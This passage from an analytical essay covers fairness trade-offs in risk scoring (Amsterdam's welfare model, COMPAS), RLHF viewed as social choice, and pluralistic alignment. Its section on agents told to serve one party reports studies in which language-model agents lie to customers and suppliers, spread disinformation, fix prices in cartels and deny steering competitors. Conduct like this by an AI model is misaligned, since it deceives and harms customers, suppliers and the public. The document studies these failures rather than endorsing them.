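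The model failed the one fairness test the city had chosen and, by the journalists' account, also failed to reduce investigations. Conflict between fairness tests did not cause this failure, but it still matters. Even if the model had passed the city's test, a Dutch applicant could have complained that flags on people like them were wrong more often, and no adjustment could have satisfied everybody.

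### The dispute over COMPAS

Researchers had worked out why after an earlier dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk, while those who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated low risk (Chouldechova 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*).

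Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, which was also true. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) reported in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that 60% of white and 61% of black defendants with a score of seven were later arrested again.

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended and checked how COMPAS had rated each group, while Northpointe grouped them by rating and checked how many reoffended. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She showed that when these proportions, called base rates, differ, an imperfect test whose high-risk ratings are equally accurate for both races must have unequal error rates.

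### Two groups of a thousand

Suppose a city screens two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 500 applications contain serious errors, a base rate of 50%, and in group B, 300 do, a base rate of 30%. In each group, the model misses 40% of the applications with serious errors, and 60% of the applications it flags have them.

In group A, the model flags 300 of the 500 true cases. If those are 60% of its flags, it has flagged 500 people, of whom 200 are innocent. The group has 500 innocent people, so 40% of them face a needless investigation.

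In group B, the model catches 180 of the 300 true cases. It must have flagged 300 people, 120 of them innocent. But this group has 700 innocent people, so only about 17% of them face a needless investigation.

Chouldechova's general formula gives the false-alarm rate among innocent people as

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)/*c* × (1 − *m*),

where *p* is the base rate, *c* is the share of flags that are correct, and *m* is the share of true cases missed. If *c* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the false-alarm rates have to differ, unless every flag is correct or the model catches nobody. The next table shows what happens when a designer changes the results for one group to equalise the false-alarm rates.

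| Change | Flags correct (A, B) | True cases missed (A, B) | Innocent people flagged (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 60% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 17% |
| Catch fewer true cases in A | 60%, 60% | 74%, 40% | 17%, 17% |
| Predict better in A | 78%, 60% | 40%, 40% | 17%, 17% |
| Flag more innocent people in B | 60%, 39% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% |

Each row passes two of the tests and fails the third. The first row also fails the city's chosen measure, because the model wrongly flags 20% of everyone in group A and 12% of everyone in group B.

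Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. They required the scores to be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are true cases. They also required true cases and innocent people each to have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

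The reason takes only a little algebra. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. With an average of *y* for true cases and *x* for innocent people, this means

*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, so *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If true cases average 0.6 in both groups, innocent people must average 0.4 in group A and 0.17 in group B. The averages for innocent people can also match only if true cases average 1 and innocent people average 0, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, a designer can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score doesn't help investigators choose whom to investigate.

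Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the three conditions can't all hold, even approximately, unless prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem also applies to human judgement, so Amsterdam still faced the conflict after it went back to caseworkers.

The theorems show only that not every gap can be removed at once. They don't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If better data raised the share of correct flags from 60% to 80% in both groups, without changing the share of true cases missed, the false-alarm rates would fall to 15% and 6%. The gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 9, and the other two measures would stay equal across the groups.

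### Counting only the money

Now suppose the city wanted only to recover money. If an investigation costs €500 and a true case brings in €1,000, it pays to investigate anyone whose chance of being a true case is above 50%. In the example, 800 investigations cost €400,000 and the 480 true cases bring in €480,000, for a gain of €80,000. The gain would be the same if group A had 120 of the false alarms and group B had 200, rather than 200 for A and 120 for B.

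This objective avoids the conflict between fairness tests because it has no term for who bears the errors. The unequal false alarms still happen, but none of the gaps in the table counts as a fault under the objective. A designer who adds a fairness test has to specify which gap matters and how much money closing it is worth.

An unselfish objective can avoid the conflict in the same way. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied how to decide which defendants to detain before trial when the objective is to maximise the number of violent crimes prevented, minus a fixed amount for each detention. They proved that the best rule applies the same risk threshold to everyone. The objective counts harm to both the public and defendants but, like the utilitarian total, ignores how that harm is distributed.

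They tried this on the Broward County data, using their own risk estimates and detaining 30% of defendants. The rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. The single threshold does hold everybody to the same standard, which is one idea of equality.

### Choosing the test by the harm

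A designer whose model cannot pass every fairness test can choose the test that measures the most serious harm. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, gives two examples. If a flag leads to an inspection, the worst error is flagging an innocent person, so false-alarm rates matter most. If it leads to an offer of help, the worst error is missing someone who needs it. The hospital score fits the second example, because flagged patients received extra care.

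Amsterdam followed this reasoning when it chose to equalise wrongful investigations. But given the city's own purpose, the choice was not obvious, because a missed error could also harm an applicant, who might later have to repay money already spent. The figures for the original model imply that it missed about 56% of the Dutch cases that warranted investigation and 41% of the non-Dutch ones. If early correction protected people from debt, the model protected non-Dutch applicants better, though it also subjected more of them to needless investigations. Anyone choosing a fairness test on the basis of harm would have to compare the distress of an investigation with the burden of a debt.

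Passing the chosen test doesn't guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. A fifth of black defendants and a fifth of white defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. The official uses previous arrests to give black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores arrests for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the official detains only black defendants.

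Weerts therefore argues that no metric can replace the legal test for discrimination. Under Dutch law, a neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. Judges have to weigh the circumstances of each case, including whether a less intrusive method would work. The Participation Council had raised a similar issue when it called the whole scheme disproportionate.

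### Changing what a flag does

A city can also keep the score and change the decision that follows. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that courts could supervise defendants outside jail, or offer them social services, instead of detaining them. In Amsterdam, a flag could have led to a phone call about a missing document. Innocent people in group A would still have received more unnecessary calls than those in group B, but a call would have burdened them much less than a home visit.

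De Zwart suggested a larger change, an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A false alarm would then mean an unnecessary letter. The fairness tests would still conflict if base rates differed, but the mistakes would do less harm. This approach has limits, because a city has to check some claims and some defendants are dangerous.

### Equality by flagging more innocent people

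The last row of the table of changes equalises false alarms by flagging another 160 innocent people in group B, without helping anyone in group A. Philosophers call this levelling down, reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. It would score perfectly on an objective that only penalises the gap between groups, just as leaving both players with nothing earned the full reward for equal payoffs in the ultimatum game.

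Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every welfare applicant. Every innocent applicant was visited, so all groups had the same false-alarm rate, 100%. One advantage was that a visit did not mark anyone out as a suspect. Weerts points out that selective checks can stigmatise a group, partly because officials find more offences wherever they look harder. But the old policy put every innocent applicant through an intrusion that a selective policy would spare most of them.

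Fairness constraints often harm some people and benefit others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of requiring Broward County courts to equalise one measure between black and white defendants while still detaining 30% of all defendants.

| Measure equalised | Detainees whom the single threshold would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
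| Share detained | 17% | 9% |
| Share detained among those with the same range of previous convictions | 10% | 4% |
| Share detained among those who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |

Each constraint would require detaining some lower-risk people and releasing the same number of higher-risk ones. The people released gain their freedom, so this is not pure levelling down. But the people detained in their place could reasonably object that equal percentages are no reason to jail them.

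A designer can rule out pure levelling down by forbidding any correction that raises one group's false-alarm rate without benefiting somebody else. The objective could instead minimise the higher of the two false-alarm rates, as maximin would. Flagging more innocent people in group B would then achieve nothing, because the rate in group A would still be 40%. Either repair replaces the goal of equality with a different welfare judgement, which the designer has to defend.

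### Eckersley's case against a single objective

Eckersley goes further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, concluding from such conflicts that high-stakes systems should not have a single fixed objective. The argument rests mainly on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

A theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius starts with a small, very happy population. It seems no worse to make those people slightly happier and add many others whose lives are barely worth living. It then seems at least as good to share well-being equally, even if the average falls. Repeating such judgements implies that a vast population in which everyone's life is barely worth living is at least as good as the original one. Most people reject this conclusion, but any objective that ranks every outcome must either imply it or contradict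 one of the earlier judgements.

Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. One version lets a system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. Suppose three principles rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Leaving only C and A undecided does not help, because the other two judgements still put A above C. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons must be left undecided.

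The other version assigns probabilities to the possible rankings. Every consistent ranking of A, B and C breaks at least one of the three principles, so at least one principle has a one-in-three or greater chance of being broken. For a cycle of *k* principles, the minimum is 1/*k*. A system could then take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a clear margin, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disempower people.

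Arrhenius showed that no complete ranking of outcomes can respect all of his principles. Eckersley cites the results on risk scores as further examples of impossibility, but Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues showed only that no imperfect model can pass all of their tests when base rates differ. A designer can still write a fixed objective that ranks the imperfect models consistently, for example by adding up the gaps on each test, but has to choose how much weight to give each gap.

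Eckersley admits that the hardest problem is deciding how an uncertain system should act. It could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but none of these is ideal. Amsterdam's officials faced the same problem when they could not tell whether Smart Check discriminated. They stopped using it and returned the work to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people, according to the city's own analysis.

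## Language models trained on the judgements of many people

Amsterdam's developers had to turn fairness into a number before they could test their model, but a language model seems not to need this step. It has learned from text what people mean by both profit and fairness, so it can act sensibly on an instruction as short as "be fair", just as it can on "maximise profit". If so, equitable objectives are harder to write only for older kinds of machine learning.

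The objection is right about the writing, but a developer still has to train the model to follow instructions well, which requires a way to score its answers. A company can eventually check advice about profit against its accounts, although luck and delay make the check less reliable. There is no similar record for advice about fairness, so somebody has to judge it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* that such judgements vary with the person, the time and the context, which often makes it impossible to collect examples with agreed correct answers.

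### Learning from comparisons

Most developers supply the judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). The method relies on the fact that people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y is

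1 / (1 + e^(*r*(Y) − *r*(X))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a score 1 point higher for X gives 73%. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Nobody has to define a good answer. But the formula gives each answer only one score, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single true score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters have no stable preference and choose only because the task requires a choice.

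### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about how siblings should share the cost of caring for a parent. Answer X says they should pay equal amounts, and answer Y says they should pay in proportion to income. Seventy raters always prefer X and thirty always prefer Y. The best-fitting scores put X ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The lead would be the same if each of the 100 raters chose X 70% of the time, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the raters disagree with one another or are individually undecided.

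The last stage of training can widen the gap. If the original model gave X and Y equally often, the trained model gives them in the ratio (7/3)ᵏ to 1, where *k* measures how strongly training favours high scores. The trained model gives X 70% of the time if *k* is 1, 84% if *k* is 2 and 99% if *k* is 5, which leaves only 1% for Y, the answer that thirty raters wanted.

Halpern and colleagues report that developers often remove minority views even earlier, by replacing several raters' judgements with the majority's judgement before fitting the scores. The data would then show X winning every time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that such votes can under-represent some social groups, and argues that picking a single winner misrepresents a question with several acceptable answers.

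When there are more than two answers, pooled scores don't always favour the majority. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting the scores, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate.

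The Borda count also depends on which answers are available. Suppose we add an answer Z, that the eldest sibling should pay everything. The seventy raters rank the answers X, Y, Z and the thirty rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the other answers in 70% of the rankings. Y beats X in 30% and Z in all of them, an average of 65%, so X comes first. If we then add a paraphrase of Z that all the raters rank next to the original, Y's average rises to 77% and Y overtakes X, although nobody has changed their mind. Such near-copies are common because developers sample the answers from a language model, which often produces the same answer in different words.

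Changing the formula for fitting the scores changes the voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) demonstrates this by recovering several classical rules from different formulas. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes recent work that reweights the comparisons so that the scores respect majority preferences. A developer who wants to protect the thirty raters would need a different rule.

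### A separate reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed one of the first such rules. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. If one reward model fits the pooled choices of several groups, its parameters must differ from those that suit a particular group by at least

*ε*(1 − *η*) / 4*D*,

where *η* is the group's share of the raters, *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *D* limits the size of the numbers that describe each answer. With two groups of 70% and 30%, the minimum error is 7/3 times as large for the smaller group. A second theorem turns this error into a minimum loss of reward for the group once the language model has been through training.

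Their remedy fits a separate reward model to each group and then applies maximin. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the language model to raise it. Developers don't need to know which group each rater belongs to, because the algorithm assigns raters to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. Somebody still has to choose the number of groups.

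In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about tone.

A larger test used Tulu 2, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different preferences. The table shows how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices as group A's share of the raters grew. It also shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

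| Training | A's choices predicted | B's choices predicted | Win rate for A | Win rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, A:B = 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 58% | 60% |

When group A was twice as large as group B, the single reward model predicted group B's choices no better than chance. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be random. MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the first row, where the groups were also equal, is the fairest comparison. Much of group B's disadvantage disappeared when the data were balanced.

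The theorem does not show that maximin can satisfy everyone. A model that gives everybody the same answers cannot fully please two groups that want opposite things, however many reward models it learns from. Comparisons also don't reveal which group is worst off, because they fix only the differences between one group's scores for different answers. If all of a group's scores rose by 10, they would fit its choices equally well, but the algorithm would treat that group as well off and stop helping it.

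### How much people care

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether preference training makes users happy on average, leaving aside how happiness is distributed among them. They describe the single reward model as the utility of a "mythical" user. In their analysis, each real user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which β measures how reliably their choices follow their utilities. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

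An example shows why some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every answer except A, which gives them nothing. If β is 5, the first group chooses A over another answer 99% of the time. The second group has only a weak preference against A, so it still chooses A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38%, or about 50% of its comparisons. Every other pair of answers also splits evenly, so the data don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though A's average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

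Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because people with a slight preference then choose the same way as people with a strong one.

Single comparisons from many people therefore don't supply the shared unit that the utilitarian total needs. More comparisons from each person could help, but in practice they are scarce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

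Nash learning reaches the lower bound exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time, without using the scores. For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about twice the lower bound, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original. The scores mostly reflect how answers fare against the ones that raters saw most often. If the original model rarely gives those answers, training has to select from the remaining ones using unreliable scores.

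Distortion measures only the average, so a method with low distortion can still be inequitable. The next table uses the earlier example of seventy raters and thirty, with each person getting 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other. It includes random dictatorship, in which the system picks a rater at random and follows that person's preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies this method because no rater can gain by lying under it. Of the methods in the table, only RLHF is limited in how far it can move from the original model.

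| Method | How often the model gives X |
|---|---|
| RLHF, *k* = 1 | 70% |
| RLHF, *k* = 5 | 99% |
| Nash learning | 100% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50% |
| Random dictatorship | 70% |

Always giving X produces the highest average, 0.7, but leaves thirty people with nothing. Maximin gives thirty people as much influence as the other seventy, and it would give one person as much influence as everyone else combined. All of these methods learn from the same comparisons, so the raters' judgements don't determine which method to use.

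### A different answer for each person

A language model can also give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that adjusts its answers to the groups a user belongs to, which may overlap. For every group at once, the method comes as close to that group's best single answer as Nash learning comes to the best answer for the whole population. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

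Personalisation works well for coffee, because my cup doesn't affect yours. It would work badly for the siblings, because the model could tell the richer one that equal payments are fair and the poorer one that payments should depend on income. Both would like their answer, but they still wouldn't agree on who pays. Giving each person a separate objective, instead of one objective for the group, helps only if their answers can differ without affecting anybody else.

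### Putting the principles in writing

Developers can also write principles down. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its judgements replace many of the raters'. *The Specification Trap* (2025) names Constitutional AI and RLHF as the methods that companies use at scale. Written principles have an advantage over pooled comparisons because outsiders can read them and object.

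A list of principles doesn't remove the need to combine people's views. Halpern and colleagues observe that somebody still has to combine them when choosing the principles, and that somebody has to use discretion when two principles conflict. A sensible list might include both "treat people equally" and "ask more of those who can afford more", which support opposite answers for the siblings. Tennant and colleagues warn that instructions of this kind rely on the model being able to apply a general principle to a particular case. Models reason much better now than they did in 2023, but a model can't work out through better reasoning alone which of two principles its developers would put first.

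Human feedback can lead an agent to depart from even a precise rule. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trained an agent to handle simulated driving dilemmas under a utilitarian rule that told it to minimise casualties. With human feedback, the agent's choices matched the rule only 42.5% of the time. In about half of the scenarios it sacrificed itself instead, which raters liked. Without the feedback, its choices matched the rule 90.3% of the time. The paper treats the raters' influence as a bias, but the raters may have thought the rule was wrong.

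### When treating everyone alike is the wrong answer

The principle that people should not be treated differently because of the group they belong to seems safe to write down. It is also easy to test, by changing the group in a question and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded this kind of equal treatment. Only three both made clear what they were testing and required a model to recognise a difference between groups.

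Sometimes the right answer depends on which group a person belongs to. In the United States, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates, and the draft applies to men but not to women. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets concern facts, such as the law or the make-up of an occupation. The other four concern values, such as whether one stereotype is more harmful than another. In each set, half of the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. The researchers calculated two scores:

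- Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model gets right.
- Contextual awareness is the number of correct distinctions, divided by that number plus the distinctions the model makes where it should treat the groups alike.

Guessing would score one third on both. Two of the ten models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Among the ten, more capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

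The researchers then told three of the larger models to avoid bias, using four prompts from earlier work, one of which was adapted from a principle in Constitutional AI. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the questions about values, but also led models to distinguish between groups where they should not have.

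Some of the expected answers are open to dispute. One set assumes that employers should make special efforts to recruit from groups underrepresented in well-paid jobs. A model whose answers oppose affirmative action would score badly on it even if it interpreted the situation perfectly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise people to use only the sets whose values they accept.

Newer models still have the problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the questions about values to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models recognise differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They therefore had each model first decide whether group membership matters and then answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna. The follow-up column averages three prompts,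 two that asked for an unbiased answer and one that only repeated the question.

| Topic | Difference awareness, asked once | After a follow-up | In two steps | All questions correct, asked once | All questions correct, in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% | 57% | 69% |
| Offensive statements | 27% | 12% | 44% | 60% | 69% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 25% | 90% | 60% | 52% |
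| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% | 68% | 61% |

The two steps helped the model to identify relevant differences on all four topics. On the last two, however, its overall accuracy fell because it also labelled differences as relevant when they were not. It classified group membership as relevant to 97% of the questions about affirmative action, when the correct figure was half.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the correct answer to the first step. Overall accuracy then rose to 86% on affirmative action and 82% on cultural appropriation, but barely changed on the other two topics. On the first two topics, the model could usually apply a distinction once it was told that one was needed, but it had more difficulty deciding when to make one.

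Equal treatment is attractive for the same reasons as the hospital's spending data, because it is easy to measure and often coincides with what designers want. But a model can score almost perfectly on it while missing the cases where designers want something other than equal treatment.

### Vague words and conflicting interests

Language models have made vague objectives much easier to write. A designer no longer has to define "harmful assumption" or "reasonable excuse" in a formula, because the model has learned roughly what people mean by these terms. The model can also follow an instruction to take turns by reading a record of who received the earlier doughnuts, without anyone designing a special memory for it. These gains also apply to vague selfish objectives, such as a comfortable ride for one passenger.

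Language models have helped much less with conflicting interests. The seventy raters and the other thirty disagree even though they all understand the siblings' question. Training on more text would help a model describe their disagreement, but would not establish how often the model should give each answer. In current practice, the training formula often determines this, and the people who choose the formula may not think of their choice as a decision about fairness.

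Training on many people's judgements also leaves open whose interests count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not represent society's preferences. A better sample of raters would only partly solve this, because the people who judge an answer are often not the people it affects, such as the siblings' parent, whose care is at stake.

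## Language-model agents told to serve one party

When a language model acts for one person or company, nobody has to combine different raters' views into one objective. A shop owner can tell an agent to sell as much as possible and judge it by its sales. Researchers have tested many agents with objectives of this kind. Most improved their measured results, but often by misleading customers, suppliers or voters.

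### Training for sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who read two messages and chose the one they preferred.

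El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one trains the model to write more messages like those most of the audience chose from each pair. The other, text feedback, also trains it to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but the training signal depended only on the audience's reactions.

The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on new products, candidates and articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harms. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the contests.

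| Task | Model | Contests won | Type of deception | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
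| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across the two models and five types of harm, harmful messages became more common in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular.

One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product listing did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The audience judged only the messages, so a message with an invented detail could win as many votes as an accurate one.

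Percentage increases make some of these changes look larger than they were. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, which is about three more pitches in every thousand. In their abstract, El and Zou report this 14% alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain came from the simpler training method, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The largest increase is harder to dismiss, because disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled. The gains also extended beyond simulated customers to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

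### A vending machine and a bank balance

Instructions can produce similar behaviour without any training on sales. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500 and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

Early models had trouble staying in business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that even the best models had runs that failed after they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing the year with an average of about $8,000. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reported that the model achieved this partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its past purchases.

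In a competitive version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can write to one another. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

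Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, a later model, joined price cartels less than its predecessors and also earned less. The testers found no deception. Deception returned with Claude Fable 5, the next model Andon Labs tested from the same developer. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it invented a competing offer to get a lower price from a supplier, and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In some of Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

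The cartels were sometimes unstable. In a July 2026 game, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to two competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

By September, three newer models had stopped colluding but still deceived suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid that suppliers had sent it duplicate shipments.

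The balances don't show that dishonesty is more profitable. Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and made $9,235 on average, less than the $11,182 average of its predecessor, Opus 5. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) describes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, beat Opus 4.7 in the competitive version using honest tactics. These models also differ in how well they manage stock and set prices, so a better test would run the same model with and without a ban on deception.

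### A harmful objective or a badly written one

These results have two possible readings. The agents may have achieved what their owners wanted but harmed other people, which in Korinek and Balwit's terms is a failure of social alignment only. Or the objective may have been a poor proxy for what the owners wanted, which is a failure of direct alignment and could harm the owners too.

Suppose 100 customers of a simulated business each ask for a $3 refund. If the agent running the business refuses them all, the year-end balance is $300 higher. If 20 of those customers then stop buying, and each would have brought in $20 of profit the following year, the owner loses $400 after the simulation ends, so the year-end balance was a poor measure of the owner's interest. If only five stop buying, the owner loses $100 and comes out $200 ahead, but the customers are $300 worse off in both cases.

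The experiments can't settle which reading is right, because neither a simulated bank balance nor an audience's vote reflects the later consequences of dishonesty. El and Zou point out that US law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a company whose agent invented product details could face legal action, but that the public usually bears the harm from deception unless a court holds the company liable. The vending-machine instructions support the first reading, since an owner who says "whatever it takes" has arguably accepted the lies in advance. Andon Labs has begun to test agents on real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where customers can complain.

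Only the first reading fits the claim that selfish objectives are easy to specify. On the second, the owner should have included lost customers, fines and a longer period in the objective, all of which are hard to estimate. These all affect one party's money, though, so the owner does not need to weigh one person's interests against another's. On the first reading, measuring profit more accurately would not help the customers, and, as with the hospital score, the pressure to change the objective has to come from someone other than the owner.

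A flat ban on lying would help on either reading, and it doesn't require weighting different people's losses. But it is hard to get a model to obey the ban when lying increases its reward. El and Zou instructed their models to be truthful, but training still made most of them less truthful. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated games where acting morally reduced their own payoff, and found that they often failed to do so even when the instructions described the moral issue explicitly. Another option is to build the rule into the reward.

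### One model trained on selfish and moral rewards

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) defines several such rewards for simple agents that play the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. The table applies four of its formulas to one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers in brackets are the points for the agent and its opponent.

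| Reward | Both cooperate (3, 3) | Only the agent cooperates (1, 4) | Only the agent defects (4, 1) | Both defect (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Total points | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality: 1 − (gap / total) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness: 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

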